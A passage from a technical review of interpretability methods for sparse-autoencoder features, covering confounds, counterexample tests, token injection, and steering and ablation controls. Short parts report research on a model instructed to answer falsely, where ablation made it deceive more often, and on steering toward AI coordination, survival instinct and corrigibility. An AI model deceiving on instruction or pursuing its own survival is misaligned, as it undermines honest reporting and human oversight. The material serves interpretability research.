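The guarantee is shakier, because it requires that swapping a latent with its knockoff leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian, which matches the latents' means and correlations but not the shape of their distribution. An SAE latent is never negative and is often exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian knockoff can be negative and is practically never zero. Two of the ten top-scoring latents were active on only 5–7% of sentences, so they are easy to tell apart from their knockoffs. The paper says in one place that it doesn't assume normality, but its abstract correctly describes the Gaussian as a stand-in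 for the true distribution.

Knockoffs are also random, and Enkhbayar used a single seed. Another draw would select a somewhat different set, but without repeats we can't tell how different. Even with perfect knockoffs, a false discovery rate of 10% is an average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 discoveries could be false, although the paper describes 10% as the maximum.

The activity filter removed more than 98% of the latents before the test. The guarantee still holds for the remaining 512, because the filter did not use the labels. But the filter would probably remove a latent for a rare trait.

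Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry signal and 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't justify the second figure, because it measures only whether a latent adds information once the other 511 are known. Two latents that both represent praise can each fail because the other is present. With such near-duplicates, this construction also makes all the knockoffs very similar to their originals, so latents that carry signal are harder to detect. A latent that carries no information about sentiment may also represent something else.

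About half of all useless latents should score lower than their knockoffs, and the procedure relies on this. The paper is therefore wrong to suggest that latents with lower scores than their knockoffs are "misleading".

### Confounds survive correction

The "keep" latent in the opening table has a d of 2.67, six times the Bonferroni threshold. It would also pass Benjamini-Hochberg and probably score higher than its knockoff. As with probes, shuffling the labels or testing on a second split does not reveal a confound, and collecting more of the same data would only make the result more significant.

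*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this distinction using a BERT with random weights. A correction for multiple tests should remove the weak correlations with sentiment. A probe on the same network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction doesn't remove that result, because even an untrained network's activations depend on the wording of its input.

Statistics can show that a latent correlates with the label "selfish" in a dataset, but the latent may be responding to a word that is common in the selfish examples, such as "keep". To find out which it responds to, researchers need to test it on selfish text without the word and unselfish text with it.

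## Testing a feature's meaning with counterexamples

Two short texts can start to test whether a "selfishness" latent responds to the word "keep". "Please keep the receipt" contains the word but isn't selfish, so activation on it is a false positive. If the latent is inactive on "The bigger share goes to me", which expresses selfishness without using the word, that is a false negative. A latent that avoids both errors is probably not a detector for "keep". It could still detect large sums or first-person sentences, so each suspected confound needs its own pair of texts.

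Classifiers given only the text can help a researcher decide which confounds to test. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on model-written solutions, 1,000 of which had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and 1,000 a low one. Some latents separated the two groups well and could have been mistaken for features of good reasoning. But a classifier based on word sequences also separated them, with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out text. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the answer was in a box averaged 0.70, though with a wide spread. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Useful counterexamples would be a sound argument that breaks off before the answer and a complete, boxed solution with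 poor reasoning.

### Three criteria and a shortlist

Ma and colleagues have the best worked-out protocol of this kind, and they applied it to latents that seem to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had found such latents by comparing step-by-step reasoning with other text. The two kinds of text differ in words such as "wait" and "therefore" as well as in reasoning, so the comparison can't show which of them a latent detects. A genuine reasoning feature, on their definition, has to meet three criteria:

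- *Reasoning specificity*: it is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- *Non-spurious correlation*: it is not active on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- *Semantic invariance*: it stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording, tone or style but keeps the logic.

They took reasoning text from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems (the s1K dataset) and from a set of reasoned answers to general questions. They took other text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. They used 1,000 texts from each source and cut each to 64 tokens. The main experiments covered seven layers across three models, each with both reasoning datasets, for a total of 14 configurations. Eight more configurations used other models or other ranking scores.

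Each configuration's 100 shortlisted latents had an average Cohen's d between 0.68 and 1.04, so the candidates met the first criterion, at least statistically. But the shortlists depended heavily on the dataset. For the same layer of a Gemma model, the mathematics and general lists shared only 11 to 32 latents.

### Injecting tokens

The next step tests the second criterion by adding a latent's favourite words to text without reasoning:

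1. Rank the tokens in the reasoning texts by how active the latent is on them, on average.
2. Insert three of the top ten into Pile texts. Three tokens are about 5% of a 64-token text.
3. Repeat this with other methods, eight in all. Some put the tokens at the start, some scatter them or replace existing words, and some insert two- or three-token phrases or keep the words that usually come before.
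4. Compute d between the texts with and without the inserted tokens, and classify the latent by the method with the largest effect.

These are the classes, with the results for the 1,400 shortlisted latents in the main experiments:

| Class | Effect of injection | Range across configurations | Share of all 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6–16% | 12% |
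| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | smaller or not significant | 10–55% | 26% |

Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates therefore responded to a few injected tokens. The additional experiments widen the range to 43–96%. The two Gemma 2 models were at the low end, and most of their responses were weak.

Choosing the best of eight methods explains little of the result, although it gives each latent eight chances to pass. With 500 texts in each group, a latent that doesn't respond to the tokens would have less than a 1% chance of reaching a d of 0.2 with at least one of the eight methods.

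It is less clear how much of a latent's activity the tokens explain, because d compares the injected texts with untouched Pile texts rather than with reasoning. Suppose a latent averages 0.5 on Pile text, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 on reasoning. If three tokens raise it to 1.3, its d is about 0.8 and it counts as token-driven, yet the tokens account for only 8% of the difference between Pile text and reasoning. For one configuration, Ma and colleagues report average activations across latents of 417 on Pile text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning, which they describe as parity. But a few very active latents dominate those averages. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical latent, injection accounted for only about a third of the difference.

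Putting the tokens at the start of the text was the most effective method for 70% of the latents in that configuration. Any stray word at the start may disturb a model. Inserting three unrelated tokens in the same positions would show how much of the effect comes from this disturbance.

### Counterexamples written by a model

Some latents respond to a style or sentence pattern rather than to single words, so token injection can miss them. Ma and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to prove spurious each of up to 20 context-dependent latents per configuration, 248 in total.

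Gemini received the latent's top tokens and some reasoning texts marked with its activations, and proposed what the latent was detecting. It then wrote five texts that fitted the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the latent's strongest examples that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process stopped once Gemini had three of each, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict on the latent.

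One latent was strongly active on simple sums that began "First, I need to". It was just as active when the same opening introduced wiping a table, and inactive when the sum of seven marbles and two marbles was reworded without that opening. Another latent was active on words such as "cube", "rectangle" and "accurately", including in a description of a sculpture.

None of the 248 latents passed. Gemini classified all of them as confounds, 236 with high confidence. The additional experiments tested another 126, and none of those passed either.

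Zero out of 248 is striking, but the procedure makes it hard for any latent to pass. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three of each to succeed, so a latent that was right 94% of the time could still fail. Many latents did much worse. In statistics covering 153 of them, 31% failed in the first round, meaning at least three of the five texts of each kind had succeeded. Three latents lasted all ten rounds.

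Running the same protocol on latents for something uncontroversial, such as French text, would help show how difficult the test is. If those latents also failed, we could conclude little about reasoning from the test. Ma and colleagues report no such control, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides some evidence on how latents respond to texts not designed to defeat them. Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 latents with good label scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Most well-labelled latents therefore respond to new text of the same kind, although the study excluded rare latents and those that needed a long context.

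The counterexamples may also be flawed, because Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the texts and gave the verdicts. Ma and colleagues published examples for 20 latents, and some are doubtful. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, a speaker works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which takes some practical reasoning. One supposed paraphrase has no reasoning left in it and only states that context helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries. Many of the others, including the table and marbles examples, work as intended.

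Blind human ratings can settle such doubts. Tian and colleagues showed raters several passages that activated a latent, plus one more text, which was another activating passage, a text written for a different latent, or a generated text that had failed to activate the latent. The raters called 79% of the non-activating generated texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. So when a generated text failed to activate a latent, the problem was usually with the latent. For a trait, raters could answer the simpler question of whether the text shows the trait.

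### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might learn the cue instead of the behaviour. They model the activation for a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. All k directions are at right angles to each other, and the SAE already has a latent for each, so a poor dictionary can't be the cause of anything the SAE misses.

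The code z minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ. Because the directions are at right angles, each coordinate can be solved separately. For a positive coordinate x, the loss is (x − z)² + λz, and setting its derivative to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best z is zero.

The cue keeps a − λ/2 however large k is. The varied part has to divide its strength among k − 1 coordinates, each with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). As k grows they shrink, and more of them fall below λ/2. The theorem limits the share of the varied part's squared length that survives, on average:

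share kept ≤ √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the cut-off λ/2 divided by the typical size of a coordinate. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives lower values than the bound. With b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25 and the results are:

| Directions, k − 1 | Typical coordinate | u | Bound on share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
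| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 144 | 0.083 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue of strength a = 1 has the same average squared length as the varied part. It keeps 0.75 of its strength, or 56% of its squared length, in all three rows.

For a TopK SAE with K active latents, a second theorem limits the share kept to K(2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1), where k is the number of directions. For K = 4, this limit is 37% with 144 directions and under 1% with 10,000.

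For selfishness, the cue would be the word "keep", and the varied part would be the many ways of putting oneself first. But the result depends on the behaviour having no stable direction. If all selfish choices shared one, the SAE would retain it just as it retains the cue. The result also depends on every text using all 144 directions a little. If a text used only two of them, equally and with the same total squared length, about 42% would survive. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motive for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train, and nobody has shown that reasoning or selfishness has the structure it assumes.

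### The dispute over reasoning features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They chose ten words typical of its reasoning from a pool that included "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". They scored each of 65,536 latents by its share of the SAE's total activation near those words minus its share elsewhere, and penalized latents that responded to only a few of the ten. They inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Steering with some of these made the model reason longer and raised its benchmark scores.

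This selection favours the latents that Ma and colleagues warn about, since a detector for the word "wait" would score well. Such a detector could also explain the steering results, because a model that writes "wait" more often will then tend to reconsider its answer.

A comparison between models is harder to explain if the latents only detect particular words. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found no latents similar to their 46, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. When they continued training the SAE on reasoning text, still with the base model, 4% appeared. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which change came first. The reasoning text contained the same "wait" and "maybe" when the base model processed it, so one would expect more of the latents to appear there if they were simple word detectors.

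Even so, the reasoning model may represent "wait" along a different direction because it uses the word differently, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that such a rotation would hide a match. The comparison also needs a baseline of how many latents unrelated to reasoning remain after the same changes. Without one, 0% is hard to interpret, since even two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds can share fewer than half of their latents.

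The two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues tested the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, choosing candidate features by Cohen's d. Of these candidates, 77% from the mathematics data and 59% from the general data responded to injected tokens. But Ma and colleagues did not specifically test the 46 features, and running the protocol on those would be the most direct way to settle the matter.

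Another disagreement is about what should count as a reasoning feature. The three criteria require one latent to track reasoning in general, but an SAE may split reasoning into parts such as planning, backtracking and checking. A planning latent would be active on a plan for assembling a bookshelf, which the protocol would count as a false positive. Reasoning may also be spread over many latents, each of which has counterexamples that are easy to find. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out this possibility or latents that respond to both a cue and some real reasoning. A researcher could test whether reasoning is spread over many latents by training a small classifier on about 20 of them and checking its score on the counterexamples.

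The unit of text may also matter, because an ordinary SAE encodes one token at a time and a change of plan takes several sentences. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) found that token-level latents predicted most properties of a reasoning step no better than simple statistical baselines, while latents for whole steps contained much more information about those properties.

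In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran the same kind of test on them. For each of five types of reasoning, they picked one latent and fixed its threshold. They then had a language model write two versions of each of 100 held-out passages, one that kept the reasoning without the cue words and one that kept cue words without the reasoning. For backtracking, a chunk-level latent detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while latents from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%.

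This is encouraging evidence that a latent can detect one type of reasoning even when the wording changes. The test favoured the chunk-level latents, though, because the retained cue words activated the token-level latents, and nobody wrote texts to exploit the chunk-level latents' weaknesses. Results across all five types of reasoning were also weaker. Wang, Yang and colleagues average the detection rate on cue-free reasoning with the rejection rate on cue words alone, so a latent that is never active scores 50%. Three of their chunk-level SAEs scored 59–64%, and the token-level ones scored 47% and 26%.

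### Counterexamples for self-interest

The protocol carries over to self-interest with little change. Suppose a model divides 100 points between itself and another player. A word detector is active on English words such as "keep", "mine" and "selfish". A topic detector is active when a text is openly about selfishness, whoever is selfish and in whatever language. A trait feature is active when the model's own choice puts its payoff ahead of the other player's. These are the responses to expect:

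| Test | Text | Word detector | Topic detector | Trait feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish words, generous act | "Call me selfish, but I can't keep this. You get 80 and I get 20." | Active | Active | Silent |
| Generous tone, selfish choice | "I want us both to enjoy this, so with warmest wishes, 80 for me and 20 for you." | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Another character's selfishness | "Dana was greedy last time and took 90. I'd like us to have 50 each." | Silent | Active | Silent |
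| Neutral option names | "I choose Teal." (Teal: 80 for the model, 20 for the other. Amber: 50 each.) | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Swapped payoffs | "I choose Teal." (Teal: 50 each. Amber: 80 for the model, 20 for the other.) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Another language | « Je suis égoïste : je garde les 100 points. » ("I'm selfish: I'm keeping the 100 points.") | Silent | Active | Active |

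A latent is least likely to pass the two rows with Teal by accident, because the response is identical in both and only the payoffs change. The researcher should measure the latent's activation only on the response, since the maximum over the whole text could come from the payoffs in the prompt. A detector for unequal splits would also pass these two rows, so the test should also include the pairs from the earlier contrast set in which the equal split is the selfish option.

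The French row tests generality as much as specificity. A latent that fails it may still represent self-interest in English, just as the "living rooms" latent described earlier worked in English but not in French. Token injection is a quick first check that involves inserting "keep", "mine" and "all" into instructions for fixing a tap, then doing the same with three unrelated words.

Each row needs many texts, with different amounts, names and situations. The researcher should fix the latent and its thresholds first, and then have people who haven't seen the activations judge whether each text shows the model favouring itself. The researcher can also check the texts by running them on a known detector for "keep". If the detector doesn't produce the pattern in the third column, something is wrong with the texts.

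Reporting the share of correct responses in each row is more informative than stopping after three failures. With 50 texts per row, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. As an invented example, suppose a latent is active on 46 of Teal's 50 selfish choices and 41 of Teal's 50 fair ones. The latent is then mostly responding to the act of choosing or to the name Teal, and a high score on the other rows would not justify its label.

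## Testing whether the model uses a feature

A latent can pass every counterexample test and still have no effect on how the model divides money. To test for an effect, a researcher changes the latent while the model plays and checks whether its choice changes. The three usual methods are steering, ablation and activation patching.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Let h be the residual-stream activation for one token, d a latent's decoder direction, with length 1, and z the latent's value on that token. Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction:

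h′ = h + αd

Zero ablation removes whatever the latent contributes. Mean ablation sets the latent to m, its average over other prompts:

h′ = h − zd

h′ = h + (m − z)d

To ablate a probe's direction, the researcher projects it out of the activation, as when removing a known confound.

Activation patching runs the model on prompt A with values taken from prompt B. The researcher can replace the whole activation or a single latent:

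h′ = h_B

h′ = h_A + (z_B − z_A)d

Suppose a "selfishness" latent has the value 6 in a game where the model keeps most of the money, 1 in a game where it shares, and 2 on average. In the first game, zero ablation subtracts 6d, mean ablation subtracts 4d, and patching from the second game subtracts 5d. Steering with α = 20 adds 20d, which is more than three times the latent's contribution in either game.

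The single-latent formulas leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction could change the model's behaviour through reconstruction error alone. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for latents that are nearly always active. Zero is a normal value for a latent that is inactive on most tokens, but an extreme one for a nearly always active latent with values around 50.

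| Method | A change in behaviour shows that | No change can mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Later layers respond to the direction at the strength added | The push was too weak, the layer was wrong, or the latent detects something without affecting the output |
| Ablation | Behaviour on these prompts depended on something along the direction | The latent was inactive, the model does not use it here, or other latents carry the same information |
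| Patching | Something that differs between the two prompts affects behaviour through the patched part | The information reaches the output through another layer, token or latent |

### Encoded and used

The distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). The researcher first trains a linear probe, for example for parts of speech. They remove the probe's directions from the activations, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The model then continues from the altered activations, and the researcher measures how well it still does its own task.

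Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose task is to predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
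| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above chance, yet removing the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused.

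The random control matters most in the second row. Removing the finer parts of speech meant removing 585 directions. Removing 585 random directions already lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, to 56.5%, so only the further drop to 12.3% is evidence about parts of speech.

Removing a property from a model's activations can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations such as subject and object, so removing those relations had also removed other information. Removing selfishness may likewise remove information about money.

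Removing phrase boundaries did not hurt BERT's predictions when it could see the word it had to predict. But when the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions. Even in the first case, the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, before the removal.

### Taking a truth probe apart

If a probe's direction affects behaviour, the SAE latents closest to it are not necessarily the cause. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether they are in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer incorrectly with "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

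They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE at that layer by probe alignment and by gradient sensitivity. Probe alignment is the absolute value of w · d, where w is the probe's direction and d is the latent's. Gradient sensitivity is the average absolute change in the model's preference for "True" over "False" per unit change in the latent. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common, well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 most probe-aligned latents were not in the top 100 for gradient sensitivity.

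Tiwari and colleagues changed the most answers by ablating latents that were on both lists. Removing 16 of these latents flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Sets of the same size flipped about 6% when they came only from the probe's list and 1% when chosen at random. Every reply was still "True" or "False".

In a second comparison, all the sets had 16 latents:

| What was removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
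|---|---|---|
| Latents chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Latents on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Latents with the highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most aligned latents moved the probe's score three times as much as the shared latents but flipped half as many answers. They also made up 13.9% of the activation's length, against 5.7% for the shared latents, so edit size doesn't explain why the shared latents flipped more answers.

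The title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, is broader than this result. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour. The probe's weights alone failed to identify the responsible latents, and taking the latents' activity into account fixed most of that problem. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about probe directions, reporting that latents similar to a probe direction tend to be about equally effective for steering.

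The random baseline is weak because the random sets matched the others only in size. Most of the 16,384 latents are inactive on any one token, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. The set drawn only from the probe's list is a more informative comparison.

Of 800 answers, 86 flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way, but the flips did not make the model honest. Tiwari and colleagues take the imbalance as a sign that the shared latents supply evidence for "True". However, the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so most flips would have been to "False" anyway. The asymmetry is real but much milder when measured as rates: 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones.

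Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which means that roughly 74 of the 90 flips replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The prompt had asked for wrong answers, so the ablation made the model follow a deceptive instruction more often. Someone who counted only flips could have wrongly concluded that the ablation switched off deception.

### Why association does not fix an effect

Guo and colleagues explain why a latent's correlation with a behaviour need not predict the effect of changing that latent. Suppose that activations have three coordinates and that the third is zero on every natural prompt. One model outputs the first coordinate. Another outputs the first coordinate plus five times the third. The two models behave identically on natural prompts, so every correlation, significance test and probe gives the same result for both. But adding one unit along the third coordinate leaves the first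 model's output unchanged and raises the second's by five.

If an intervention moves activations in a direction in which natural prompts never differ, no statistic computed from natural prompts can determine the size of its effect, or even the sign. Steering often moves activations in such directions. In Guo and colleagues' test groups, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions spanned by the observed activations. However, each group had at most eleven prompts and so spanned at most ten directions, and larger groups would have covered more.

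A researcher who has the model's weights can get the missing information from gradients. The gradient lists how much the output would change per unit of change in each coordinate, and one backward pass through the model computes it for a prompt. The predicted effect of an edit Δ is its average product with the gradient:

predicted effect = average of (Δ · gradient)

A linear probe also implies a prediction, namely its slope times the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the two predictions is exactly

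probe's prediction − gradient's prediction = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

Each term corresponds to a different mistake:

- The *Stein residual* arises when the output does not follow a straight line. If a latent is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest, and the output switches sharply from 0 to 1 in between, the probe finds a slope of 0.1. At both values the true local slope is zero, so a small push does nothing.
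- The *omitted-variable term* arises when the probe reads one thing and the model uses another that varies with it. Suppose a "keep" latent and a payoff latent always have equal values, and only the payoff latent affects the choice. A probe on the "keep" latent predicts the choice perfectly, and steering with "keep" has no effect.
- The *edit–gradient covariance* arises when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. If a latent is 4 on prompts where the slope is 1, and 0 on equally many prompts where the slope is 0, ablating it changes the output by −2 on average. Multiplying the average edit (−2) by the average slope (0.5) gives only −1.

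In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top latent in a statistical ranking barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their aggregate results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

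The aggregate results cover four models and ten tasks, from capital cities to arithmetic. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance (50%) because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe used only the last token of the prompt, and in three of the four models about a third of the selected latents affected the output but had little or no activation at that token. A probe that used every token would make fewer such errors, though in a later check probes on averaged activations still overstated the effects.

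Gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, and usually predicted the right sign for a step as large as the latent's highest observed value. At five times that size, most of the measured effects differed from the prediction by more than half, so the effects of strong steering have to be measured directly.

Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the edit, which for ablation is the latent's own value, so a latent with a steep gradient but a value of zero correctly gets a predicted effect of zero. This helps explain why gradients do so well here, when the latents with the highest gradient sensitivity flipped only 5.4% of answers in Tiwari and colleagues' study. That study's ranking ignored how active each latent was.

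### Whether labels predict steering

A latent with a good label may not steer well. *AxBench* compared methods for detection and steering in two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts taken from SAE labels. For detection, each method classified text by whether it contained a concept. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method steered it toward the concept. A judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

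The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by repeating the concept at the expense of the answer. These are the averages:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
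| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. SAE latents chosen by how well they detected the concept were far better detectors than those chosen by label, but slightly worse for steering. Word counts detected concepts almost as well as the probe did, which suggests that much of the detection task was probably about vocabulary.

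Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found the same split across 15 tasks and ten models. Directions built from activations were best at detecting features, while those built from gradients were best at changing behaviour. This is expected because gradients measure how sensitive the output is to changes.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute the poor SAE results to the choice of latents. They give each latent two scores, both based on the 20 words that its decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those words. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability and rank of those words after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

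Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers, and output scores were high in late ones. One latent in an early layer was active on "primary", and amplifying it made the model repeat "school". Another latent had an input score of zero but promoted "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with high output scores gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that *AxBench* reported. The filter accounts for only part of this gain. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test without it, they got 0.293 and 0.387. These scores may be higher than *AxBench*'s because the instructions drawn were different or the judge was inconsistent. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the other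 methods were tested on every concept. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

The output score is also poorly suited to traits because it is higher for latents that promote particular words, and a disposition to take the larger share need not promote any. In the game with plans called Teal and Amber, for example, the selfish answer is "Teal" half the time. Filtering by output score could therefore easily discard the latent for the trait.

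The largest comparison is between whole SAEs. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured how well each SAE's labels predicted activations and how well its latents steered the model. The rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, which means that in a pair of SAEs, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

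They then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Among these, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so the scores partly reflect luck, which could weaken any correlation.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also report that their selection beats the output score by 52.5%, but that figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unfiltered SAEs. Compared directly, their scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher in the three models.

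Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", removed latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, but not to prompting. This shows that some latents have accurate labels and steer well. The test is easier than *AxBench*, because it includes only concepts that had a well-matched latent.

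Wang, Hu and colleagues found that the link between labels and steering was strongest at an L0 of about 50 and absent at 520 and above. Jørgensen and Hansen found that latents from less sparse SAEs can steer too. Both findings can be true because individual latents may steer well even in an SAE whose label scores don't predict steering.

Most of these concepts are topics or words. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also tested some that are closer to traits, using 50 prompts for each. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards coordination with other AIs increased the share of matching answers by 24 percentage points when the direction came from a probe and by 38 when it came from a difference of means. The gains were 10 and 14 points respectively for a survival instinct, and 14 with both methods for corrigibility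 (willingness to accept correction). With only 50 prompts, the gap between 24 and 38 points is seven answers.

A label can also be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), a latent in Gemma-2-2B-it was active on disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Subtracting a moderate amount of its direction reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%. It also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied and fluent as before. This switch to "we" could not have been predicted from the label. A planned search through 50 latents in another model, Qwen3-1.7B, found no other clear case of such a switch. That does not show that these switches are rare, because steering strong enough to change the style of Qwen's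 answers also made its text repetitive.

### Controls for an intervention

Each control below rules out a different way in which an intervention can appear to work.

- *Random directions of equal norm.* Any large push disturbs a model. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions reduced the variety of words to 65% of normal, exactly as much as a real latent at the same strength. The comparison has to use the length of the whole edit. Their three latents, added together at strength 500, pushed about as hard as one latent at 955.
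- *Random latents matched for activity.* A random direction may point nowhere that the model ever goes, and a random latent is usually inactive. Suitable controls are latents that are about as active as the candidate on the same prompts and have nothing to do with the trait. They show whether removing any busy latent would have had the same effect.
- *Dose-response in both directions.* If a direction represents selfishness, adding more of it should make gifts smaller, and subtracting it should make them larger. One Qwen latent behaved this way, with philosophical vocabulary rising from 0% of answers to 99% as the strength went from −1,000 to +500. The disclaimer latent in Qwen did not. Disclaimers appeared in 88% of normal answers, 3% at −1,000 and none at +1,000.
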